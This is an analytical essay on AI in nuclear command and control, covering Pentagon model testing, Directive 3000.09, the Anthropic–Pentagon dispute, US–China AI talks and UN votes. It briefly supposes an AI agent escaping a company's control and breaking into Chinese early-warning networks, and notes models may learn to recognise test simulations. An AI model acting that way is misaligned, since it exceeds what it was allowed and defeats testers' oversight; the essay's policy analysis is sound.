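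Because nobody can inspect a large neural network rule by rule, testers have to run it on many cases and count the errors.

The best public description of how the Pentagon tests a language model comes from a lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that mimic real uses and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. A deployed model doesn't change, so the military uses exactly what it tested, which helps certification. But engineers can't patch a model like conventional software, so they have to train a new one and the testing starts again.

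This seems a sensible way to test a tool that summarises reports, but it is much less convincing for one that judges whether an attack is real, because real nuclear crises have been rare. Testers can generate simulated attacks, but a model that does well on them may only have learned what simulations look like. A simulation can also be mistaken for a real attack, as happened in 1979. Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, so exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

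Testing NC3 software also misses AI used outside those systems. Shanahan cites image recognition from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance footage, and language models that help analysts frame a problem. Either could shape what a president hears without anyone in the nuclear chain knowing AI was involved. The Biden administration's 2024 framework addressed a small part of this problem. Liang reports that it allowed intelligence reports based "solely" on AI output as long as the reader got sufficient warning. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the framework largely let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks.

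AI can also enter a warning system by helping to write its code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. A program that AI helped to write may still follow fixed rules, and it would fall outside any pledge about humans in the loop. An engineer can inspect such rules, but someone would have to do it.

Checking whether weapons work under realistic conditions takes staff and money. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that does this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

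### Directive 3000.09 and the pressure for speed

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, senior officials review it before formal development begins and again before it enters service. Among other things, they consider whether realistic tests show that it behaves as its commanders expect, and whether it will break off or ask for instructions if it can't complete an attack as planned. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

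The directive doesn't cover warning software, which is an obvious gap in a nuclear safeguard. It does cover autonomous conventional weapons that might hit a rival's early-warning radars. Reviewers could insist that a drone be able to recognise such a radar and avoid attacking it. But the standard of "appropriate" judgement doesn't require them to, and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means either.

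In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would turn the review process into law and explain the standard. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and a central repository would track failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is firmer than section 1638. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear *targeting*, so AI could still help to assess an attack and prepare the options. The committee gave the testing work to the office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

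The committee's draft is not law, and provisions from one chamber's draft can drop out when negotiators combine the texts. They released a combined text for the whole act on 8 December 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Without a statute, the directive remains a department policy that the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite.

Those leaders want to move faster. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth dealt with responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In June the president ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and a later Pentagon memo set deadlines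 for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

None of this repeals Directive 3000.09. But a reviewer who delays a weapon will now be holding up a priority of both the president and the secretary, and may have less test evidence to justify the delay.

### Britain, Russia and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules on dependable AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936. They cover AI projects across the ministry, from early research to retirement. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the serious ones upwards. The rules apply to logistics software as much as to weapons, and the ministry judges its own compliance. To prevent a hasty response to a false alarm, Britain relies much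 more on keeping its submarines at several days' notice to fire than on these rules. It apparently also relies on trust in its crews, because British submarines are not known to have a coded lock that only London can open.

Russia's older nuclear controls are well known in outline. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a communications briefcase, the General Staff passes on the codes that release the weapons, and a separate directorate of the defence ministry guards the warheads in storage. Russia does not appear to have published how it tests AI software for its nuclear forces, who approves that software, or whether its early-warning system uses AI.

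China long kept most of its warheads in storage, apart from its missiles, so nobody could launch quickly, whatever a computer reported. This safeguard protects against a misleading assessment better than any lock because it gives people time to discover the mistake. China seems to be giving up some of that protection. Outside analysts think it may now keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, and a launch-on-warning posture would require it to keep more there. China has published general position papers on military AI, but it does not appear to have published its rules for locks and crews, or any test that AI must pass before its nuclear forces can use it.

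Both countries may have controls that they have not made public. Their leaders have strong reasons of their own to fear an unauthorised launch, and probably guard against it carefully. It is less clear that they guard against bad software as carefully, since a military can see that a weapon is missing but may not discover that a model's judgement is poor until an important decision depends on it.

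### Limits set by a supplier

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from private companies, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, tried to keep its own limits on how its model could be used. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using the model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

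In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. According to the government, Anthropic also offered to consider exceptions if officials telephoned in real time, which the Pentagon described as demanding an "approval role" in operations.

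Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had linked that label to sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In response to the order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

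Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

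On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a reasonable case that it should set military policy, since nobody elected Anthropic to do so. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would be intolerable in nuclear command, where an official with six minutes to decide would have no time to ask a software company for an exception.

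The "all lawful uses" standard makes the law the only limit on use, and section 1638 would not clearly forbid a warning system that raised the alarm without an operator's check.

Anthropic's terms would not have prevented a model from rating a radar track as a probable attack for an officer to read, because that use involves neither autonomous warfare nor surveillance of Americans. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about whether a supplier could protect nuclear decisions, since Anthropic wasn't trying to protect them.

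In the Anthropic case, both the government and a judge raised doubts about the technology itself. The Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable". If these concerns justify keeping Claude out of sensitive systems, they also justify caution about its replacements. Yet OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, which left limited time to test the replacements.

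### How much weight the controls can bear

Internal controls act directly on weapons and computers, and they help even if no other state adopts them. A country that tests its warning software properly makes its rivals safer too, whether or not they believe it has done so. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests how a state might set its own limits. AI is less risky where the stakes are small, people have time to review the output, there are clear criteria for judging it, and engineers can isolate the system if it fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out comes close to meeting all these conditions, while assessing an attack under launch on warning meets hardly any.

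The controls differ a good deal in how easily someone can get round them.

| Control | What it acts on | Who judges whether it works | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | The weapon itself | Weapon engineers and inspectors | Whoever sets the codes |
| Two-person rule | Crews and guards | Their commanders | Commanders, or two people acting together |
| Two-sensor confirmation | Attack warnings | Warning centres | A leader who decides not to wait |
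| Failsafe review | Weapons, NC3 and warning systems | The reviewers, then the Pentagon and Congress | Officials who ignore the advice |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that select and engage targets | Senior Pentagon officials | The deputy secretary, by waiver |
| British AI rules | AI projects across the Ministry of Defence | The ministry | The ministry |
| Supplier's terms | Uses named in the contract | Nobody, if the supplier cannot see the use | A customer who refuses to sign |

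A coded lock on a nuclear weapon keeps working when the government changes, and removing it takes engineers, money and an explanation to Congress, while a new government can change a policy with just a signature. American nuclear weapons have had these locks under every president since Kennedy, but the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI changed within a year of Trump's return to office.

The controls that are hard to remove mostly prevent unauthorised use, while protection against a misleading assessment depends largely on tests, reviews and habits that a busy administration can neglect. Engineers could build a more durable safeguard, such as a separate display of raw sensor readings that no software update could alter. A government could install one on its own, but, as with the Minuteman codes, outsiders would have to take its word that the display existed and that crews used it.

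## What have informal talks and non-binding texts produced?

A government that installed a separate display of raw sensor readings would give its rivals less reason to fear its warning system, but only if they heard about the display and believed it existed. Talks are the obvious way to tell them. Governments have often discussed military AI since 2023, but these talks have produced little on nuclear weapons. The United States and China have published one sentence on who decides to use nuclear weapons. They have also promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents, which does not appear to be working yet. Larger groups of states have produced longer texts, but the biggest military powers have become less willing to endorse them.

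### One meeting and one sentence

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met for one day in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides published no joint text and did not meet again in that format before Biden left office.

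A first meeting can be useful simply because officials learn whom to call. But neither delegation's leader came from the armed forces, so the meeting was a poor place to discuss warning systems. It also showed how easily a conversation about safety can turn into one about export controls on chips.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so each can quote the other's account. In May, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make such a promise, but Russia didn't join in.

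The sentence required little concession from China or the United States, since nobody in either government was openly proposing to let a machine decide on nuclear war. It also covers only one of the six steps to a launch. The timing made it harder to build on. Biden had two months left in office, and China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so the officials who might have worked out what "human control" meant were no longer meeting.

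### Beijing and Washington, 2026

After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi had talked about AI there, Asia Times reports. They signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Both governments said that they would build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", and the White House repeated the phrase in a fact sheet three days after the leaders met. In nuclear policy, the term usually means that neither side is tempted to strike first. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets the Chinese usage much more broadly, as an attempt to frame the whole relationship, including politics and trade. Because neither government had to define the term, an American official could take it as a commitment about missiles and a Chinese official could take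 it as one about tariffs and Taiwan.

The Trump administration's first official AI dialogue with China followed in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. According to Asia Times, the planned agenda ranged from cyberattacks on infrastructure to the effects of powerful models on military power and jobs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of trade consultations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Leaving out export controls was probably wise after the Geneva talks.

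While officials negotiated an alert system, Trump publicly played down the need for new rules. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him on AI before the summit: "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too. But Xi urged safeguards at the White House meeting that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

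The two governments used different terms when they published their results on 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI. The list that China's foreign ministry (2026) published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and never uses the American term.

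AI researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than people, so the term would not normally cover software that sorts radar tracks. An American officer who had to report "SI incidents" might reasonably leave out a fault in such software, while a Chinese officer who had to report "AI incidents" might include it. Trump may use the term only because he prefers the name.

Separately from the eight main results, China's list includes an agreement by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could stop disputes from escalating.

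The US and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, and in 2015 they agreed on rules for using it in a crisis. But China declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Another memorandum will help only if it makes someone more likely to answer, for example by naming the officer on duty and requiring regular test calls. Neither government has published such terms.

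### What an incident channel could do

Under the plan for the AI dialogue that Bessent described on 10 November, the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

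Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. These gaps remained in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is operating. Officials may have quietly exchanged telephone numbers, but duty officers in both countries would need more than that to be ready to use the channel.

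Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which breaks into Chinese computer networks, including some that carry data from early-warning satellites. Chinese technicians find the intrusion during a dispute over Taiwan and have to decide whether it's the first stage of an American attack. A quick message from Washington could help a lot, especially if it included technical details that let the technicians find and remove the agent. They could check those details even if they didn't trust Washington.

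A bare assurance that the intrusion was an accident would be much less convincing, because a real attacker would send the same message. The channel would also be of little help to a state with only minutes to judge a missile warning, because an official would have to recognise the fault, get permission to admit it and reach someone in Beijing who could pass the explanation to the people assessing the warning. The channel therefore suits incidents that develop over hours or days, such as a leaked cyber tool or a drone that has lost its communications link.

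Which office receives the message also matters. The AI channel came out of talks led by the US Treasury, while the crisis memorandum is between the two militaries. An AI model that disrupts a warning network would concern both. If the two channels don't share information, the Treasury could know that a malfunction caused the disruption while Chinese officers were still asking the Pentagon whether it was an attack.

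Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. This seems right, and is a reason to use the channel for minor incidents too, because officials who have exchanged reports about small faults will know what a normal message looks like and how long a reply takes. However, each report would reveal a weakness to a competitor. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described the same tension between the risk the two countries share and their race with each other.

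### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, with slightly different meanings.

He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This covers decisions of any size, but the machine still makes them, and "involved" could mean merely watching. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is firmer but leaves out minor ones. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an operation would satisfy this version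 even if software then chose every target.

The 2024 sentence was narrower and better drafted.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions by AI, or "major" actions and operations |
| Role of people | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| Nuclear weapons | Named | Not named |
| Conventional strikes | Only a general call for prudence | Covered, at least if they are "major" |
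| Source | Accounts by both governments | A television interview with an American official |

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding could partly cover AI-guided conventional weapons, which the Lima sentence leaves out. An attack on a national warning network would surely count as a major operation, but a single drone straying towards a radar might not, even though the other side could find it just as alarming.

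Beijing has not publicly confirmed this account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This fits what Bessent said and is stronger in one respect, because Xi spoke of control. But it was one leader's appeal about AI in general. The Xinhua report mentions no agreement on military decisions, though it does mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

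China may have left the point out for a mundane reason, such as wanting officials to settle the wording first. There is some precedent for a delay. After the May summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. Chinese statements at the time did not affirm this, but China's list of results in September included a milder call for Tehran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The list included nothing, however, to match the American claim in May that Xi shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea. So China may publish softer wording on the Shenzhen understanding later, or Bessent may have read more into Xi's remarks than Xi intended.

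Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved in Shenzhen. Neither side cancelled anything because of it, which is modest evidence for Bessent's view.

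### What experts have supplied

Officials who have only a few hours to negotiate at a summit need someone to have thought the subject through beforehand. Experts do some of this preparation in Track 2 talks, which are held between experts only.

The most concrete product is *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published in 2021. American and Chinese specialists wrote it together. It describes the danger of cyber intrusions into nuclear command systems. A spy who wants to read messages on a network needs much the same access as an attacker who wants to block them, so a defender who finds an intruder's code can't be sure what it is for. In quiet times the defender would probably remove the code and protest, but in a crisis the discovery could persuade a leader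 that the country was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

Entanglement makes this worse, because an intruder looking for conventional war plans may end up in a system that also carries nuclear orders. The specialists recommended restraint in such operations, including steps each government could take alone, such as requiring senior leaders to approve any cyber operation that might touch the other side's nuclear command. This wouldn't stop spying, but it would make a junior team less likely to cause a nuclear scare without the leadership knowing.

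The report doesn't depend on AI, but much of it applies to AI agents that look for weaknesses in networks. It also shows that experts can discuss subjects that officials find difficult. A serving Chinese officer could hardly discuss the vulnerability of China's command network with Americans, but a retired one can discuss command networks in general, and both governments can disown the result.

Informal talks have also produced useful vocabulary. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have published a glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because the US and Chinese governments could not agree in September on what to call AI. If they ever try to define "human control", they could at least start from definitions that experts on both sides have argued over.

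It's harder to show that such talks changed policy. Experts had discussed human control of nuclear weapons for years before the Lima statement, but Biden's officials already had their own pledge from 2022 and might have asked China to match it without those discussions. Chinese participants usually work for institutions close to the state, so American experts can't always tell a personal view from an official message. Sometimes this ambiguity makes the talks attractive. At track 2 nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese participants said that their country could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. Reuters reported the remark, which Washington could take as a signal even though Beijing had made no promise.

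### The P5 and the missing text on AI

The P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, have met since 2009 to discuss disarmament and risk reduction. They published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. In January 2022 their leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said they intended to keep strengthening national measures to prevent unauthorised or unintended use. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The five have kept meeting since then, mainly at the level of experts and working officials.

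The 2022 declaration by China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States covers unintended use of nuclear weapons, which is relevant because a warning system could mistake a training tape for an attack. But the five states do not appear to have published any joint text on AI. Britain, France and the United States made their August 2022 promise on human control without China and Russia.

All five P5 states have since endorsed human control in some form, so a joint sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons seems achievable. It would have to be close to the Lima wording, because Russia objects to most of the stricter terms. The main gain would be a Russian promise directly to the other four. The P5 could also compare how they each check a missile warning, without revealing how their sensors work. That would be more useful than a joint sentence, but is probably much harder while Russia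 is at war in Europe. India and Pakistan, whose leaders may have the least time to decide, are not P5 members.

### The American declaration and three summits

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration is politically but not legally binding. Endorsing governments say they will test military AI throughout its life, give senior officials oversight of the uses with the most serious consequences, and train operators to understand a system's limits. They also say they will be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

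These measures would help with warning software and with drones that fly near radars. The declaration contains more about engineering than any of the nuclear pledges, but it no longer mentions nuclear weapons. The February 2023 version included a call for states to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States removed that passage before it opened a revised version for endorsement in November, probably because most of the states it hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons and little wish to endorse a text on how others should use theirs. More than fifty governments endorsed the revised version, including Britain and France, but China and Russia did not.

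The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, open to governments, companies and researchers. Each summit produced a short text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
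| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

Because of the war in Ukraine, the organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague. The text from that meeting was very general, which is probably why China could accept it. In Seoul the organisers proposed a more detailed "blueprint for action". It included the full American, British and French formula on human involvement in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint.

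Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Together with China's decision not to endorse the Seoul text, this suggests that in late 2024 Beijing would promise that a person makes the decision, but nothing about the warnings and options that reach that person. China may have had other objections to the Seoul text, including that American allies had largely written it. If this reading is right, an American negotiator who wants a commitment on "informing" the decision will have to offer something in return.

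The American refusal in Spain matters more for the future of these summits. The Trump administration has kept the pledge on nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, extended something like it to conventional operations with China. So it doesn't object to every promise about the role of humans in military AI, but it seems to prefer short statements made alone or with one rival to principles drafted by dozens of governments. Such statements are quicker to make and involve the states that have the weapons. But the wider texts contain the detail about testing, training and shutting systems down, and they now lack the support of the states with the two largest military AI programmes.

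### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, resolution 79/239, in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle and asked governments for their views, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons, which include warning software and decision support. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it. Russia has long argued that such questions belong in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions require consensus.

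The replies may be more useful than the resolution. They include Pakistan's statement on human control, so others can now ask a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT to explain a written position. A second resolution, 80/58, called in 2025 for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These let governments and outside experts discuss military AI without negotiating a text. The format suits states that have barely begun to form a policy, but it cannot oblige the nuclear powers to say anything.

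Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, addresses the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for people to keep control of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States, which all promise human control themselves, voted against it.

The three Western governments restated their 2022 commitment in France's explanation of vote, so they were not rejecting the principle. They had also endorsed that commitment as part of an international document, the 2024 Seoul text, so the difference was who wrote the wording.

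This matters partly because the three governments decide for themselves which actions their promise treats as "critical", while a general demand for human control over command systems could cover the software that already identifies missile launches. It also matters because the resolution makes human control part of a campaign for nuclear disarmament. The three governments expect to rely on nuclear deterrence for decades and would rather not vote for a text that treats AI as another reason to give up nuclear weapons.

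Russia's vote is consistent with its earlier objection to loosely defined terms for human control. An undefined term in a UN resolution creates no legal duty, but other governments can quote it in later negotiations and treat it as settled.

These are understandable reasons for not voting yes, but weaker reasons for voting no. The resolution was not binding, and 44 governments abstained. The four could have done the same and explained which systems they thought the text should leave out. Instead, they opposed a principle they claim to follow, which makes the national promises look less reliable to non-nuclear governments than they may really be.

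Later UN votes on AI have mostly avoided the nuclear question. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47, citing a UN press release. Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

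The draft leaves out military uses of AI. Russia wants the UN to have a central role in governing civilian AI, where American companies lead, but has resisted new UN work on military AI. That position is convenient for Russia, but American policy is not much more consistent. The United States supports human control in its own reports but opposed it in resolution 80/23.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons get much broader support. 163 states backed one at the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. However, AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome of the November 2026 talks on the subject.

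### Why the talks keep stopping

Talks between the United States and China have a poor record of continuing through bad periods.

| When | What stopped | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Track 2 talks on nuclear weapons | Washington withdrew funding | Experts met again in March 2024 |
| August 2022 | Several military dialogues | The Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan | The presidents agreed to resume them in November 2023 |
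| February 2023 | A call between defence ministers | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The ministers spoke in April 2024 |
| After May 2024 | The AI dialogue | Neither side gave a clear reason, and Washington then changed government | New talks began in September 2026 |
| July 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | US arms sales to Taiwan | They did not resume under Biden |

Two of these five interruptions were about Taiwan, the most likely place for a war between the two countries. China stops talks because it is an easy way to show anger without risking a clash. The protest works because Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does. But contacts then tend to disappear just as both militaries become more active and more likely to misread each other, and an incident channel that followed the same pattern would be unavailable at those times.

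The United States has also interrupted talks or let them lapse. The two AI dialogues were more than two years apart, and the second began with different American officials, a different lead department and a new name for the technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) even calls the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue. Whatever the Geneva delegations had learned about each other's terms and ministries was much less useful by then.

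The written results have lasted better than the meetings. No government has withdrawn the Lima sentence, and China's 2025 white paper went a little further by promising human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Keeping such a statement in place requires no funding, and withdrawing it brings no obvious gain. A communication channel would be a more valuable achievement because it needs people on both sides who will respond in a crisis, but that also makes it easier to lose.

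To keep the channel out of ordinary diplomacy, the United States and China could agree that neither will suspend it in protest. Duty officers could also exchange test messages, so that a failure to reply is noticed at once. China may refuse, since it would be giving up a way to punish Washington. But its forces would also benefit from a quick explanation if an American system went wrong near the Chinese coast.

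Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A Chinese text repeating what Bessent said about military operations would confirm that Beijing accepts the Shenzhen understanding. The incident channel would only need the two governments to announce which offices will answer it.

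## Have earlier nuclear restraints without a treaty lasted?

If Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding, it will be one of many promises about weapons that governments have made since the 1950s without a treaty in force. Such promises have had mixed results. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and has apparently kept its word since. The Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing after less than three years and then set off the largest bomb ever built. In the most ambitious case, three presidents took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service in 1991–92 without negotiating a written agreement.

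### Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin, 1991–92

Tactical nuclear weapons have shorter ranges than strategic ones and are meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. In 1991 they included artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and bombs. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile range from about 15,000 to 22,000. START, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed that July after nine years of talks, limited only strategic weapons. In August, Soviet hardliners held President Gorbachev prisoner for three days in a failed coup. Officials in Washington began to worry about who would control the warheads if the Soviet Union broke up, and they could not wait nine years to negotiate another treaty.

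On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced nuclear cuts that nobody had expected, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (2018). He asked the Soviet Union to reciprocate but didn't make the cuts conditional on its reply, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's promises on behalf of Russia and specified what fraction of some types of weapons would be eliminated.

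| Weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too | Repeats the promise |
| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove all, destroy many | Remove all to central storage | Destroy a third |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | Not covered | Store centrally, destroy a "portion" | Destroy half |
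| Weapons for aircraft | Remove those of land-based naval aircraft | Store those of land-based naval aircraft | Destroy half of all air-launched tactical weapons |

Bush's naval promise applied in "normal circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that this wording implicitly kept the right to put the weapons back on ships in a crisis. The presidents also announced steps on strategic forces. Bush took bombers off alert, and Gorbachev paused nuclear testing for a year.

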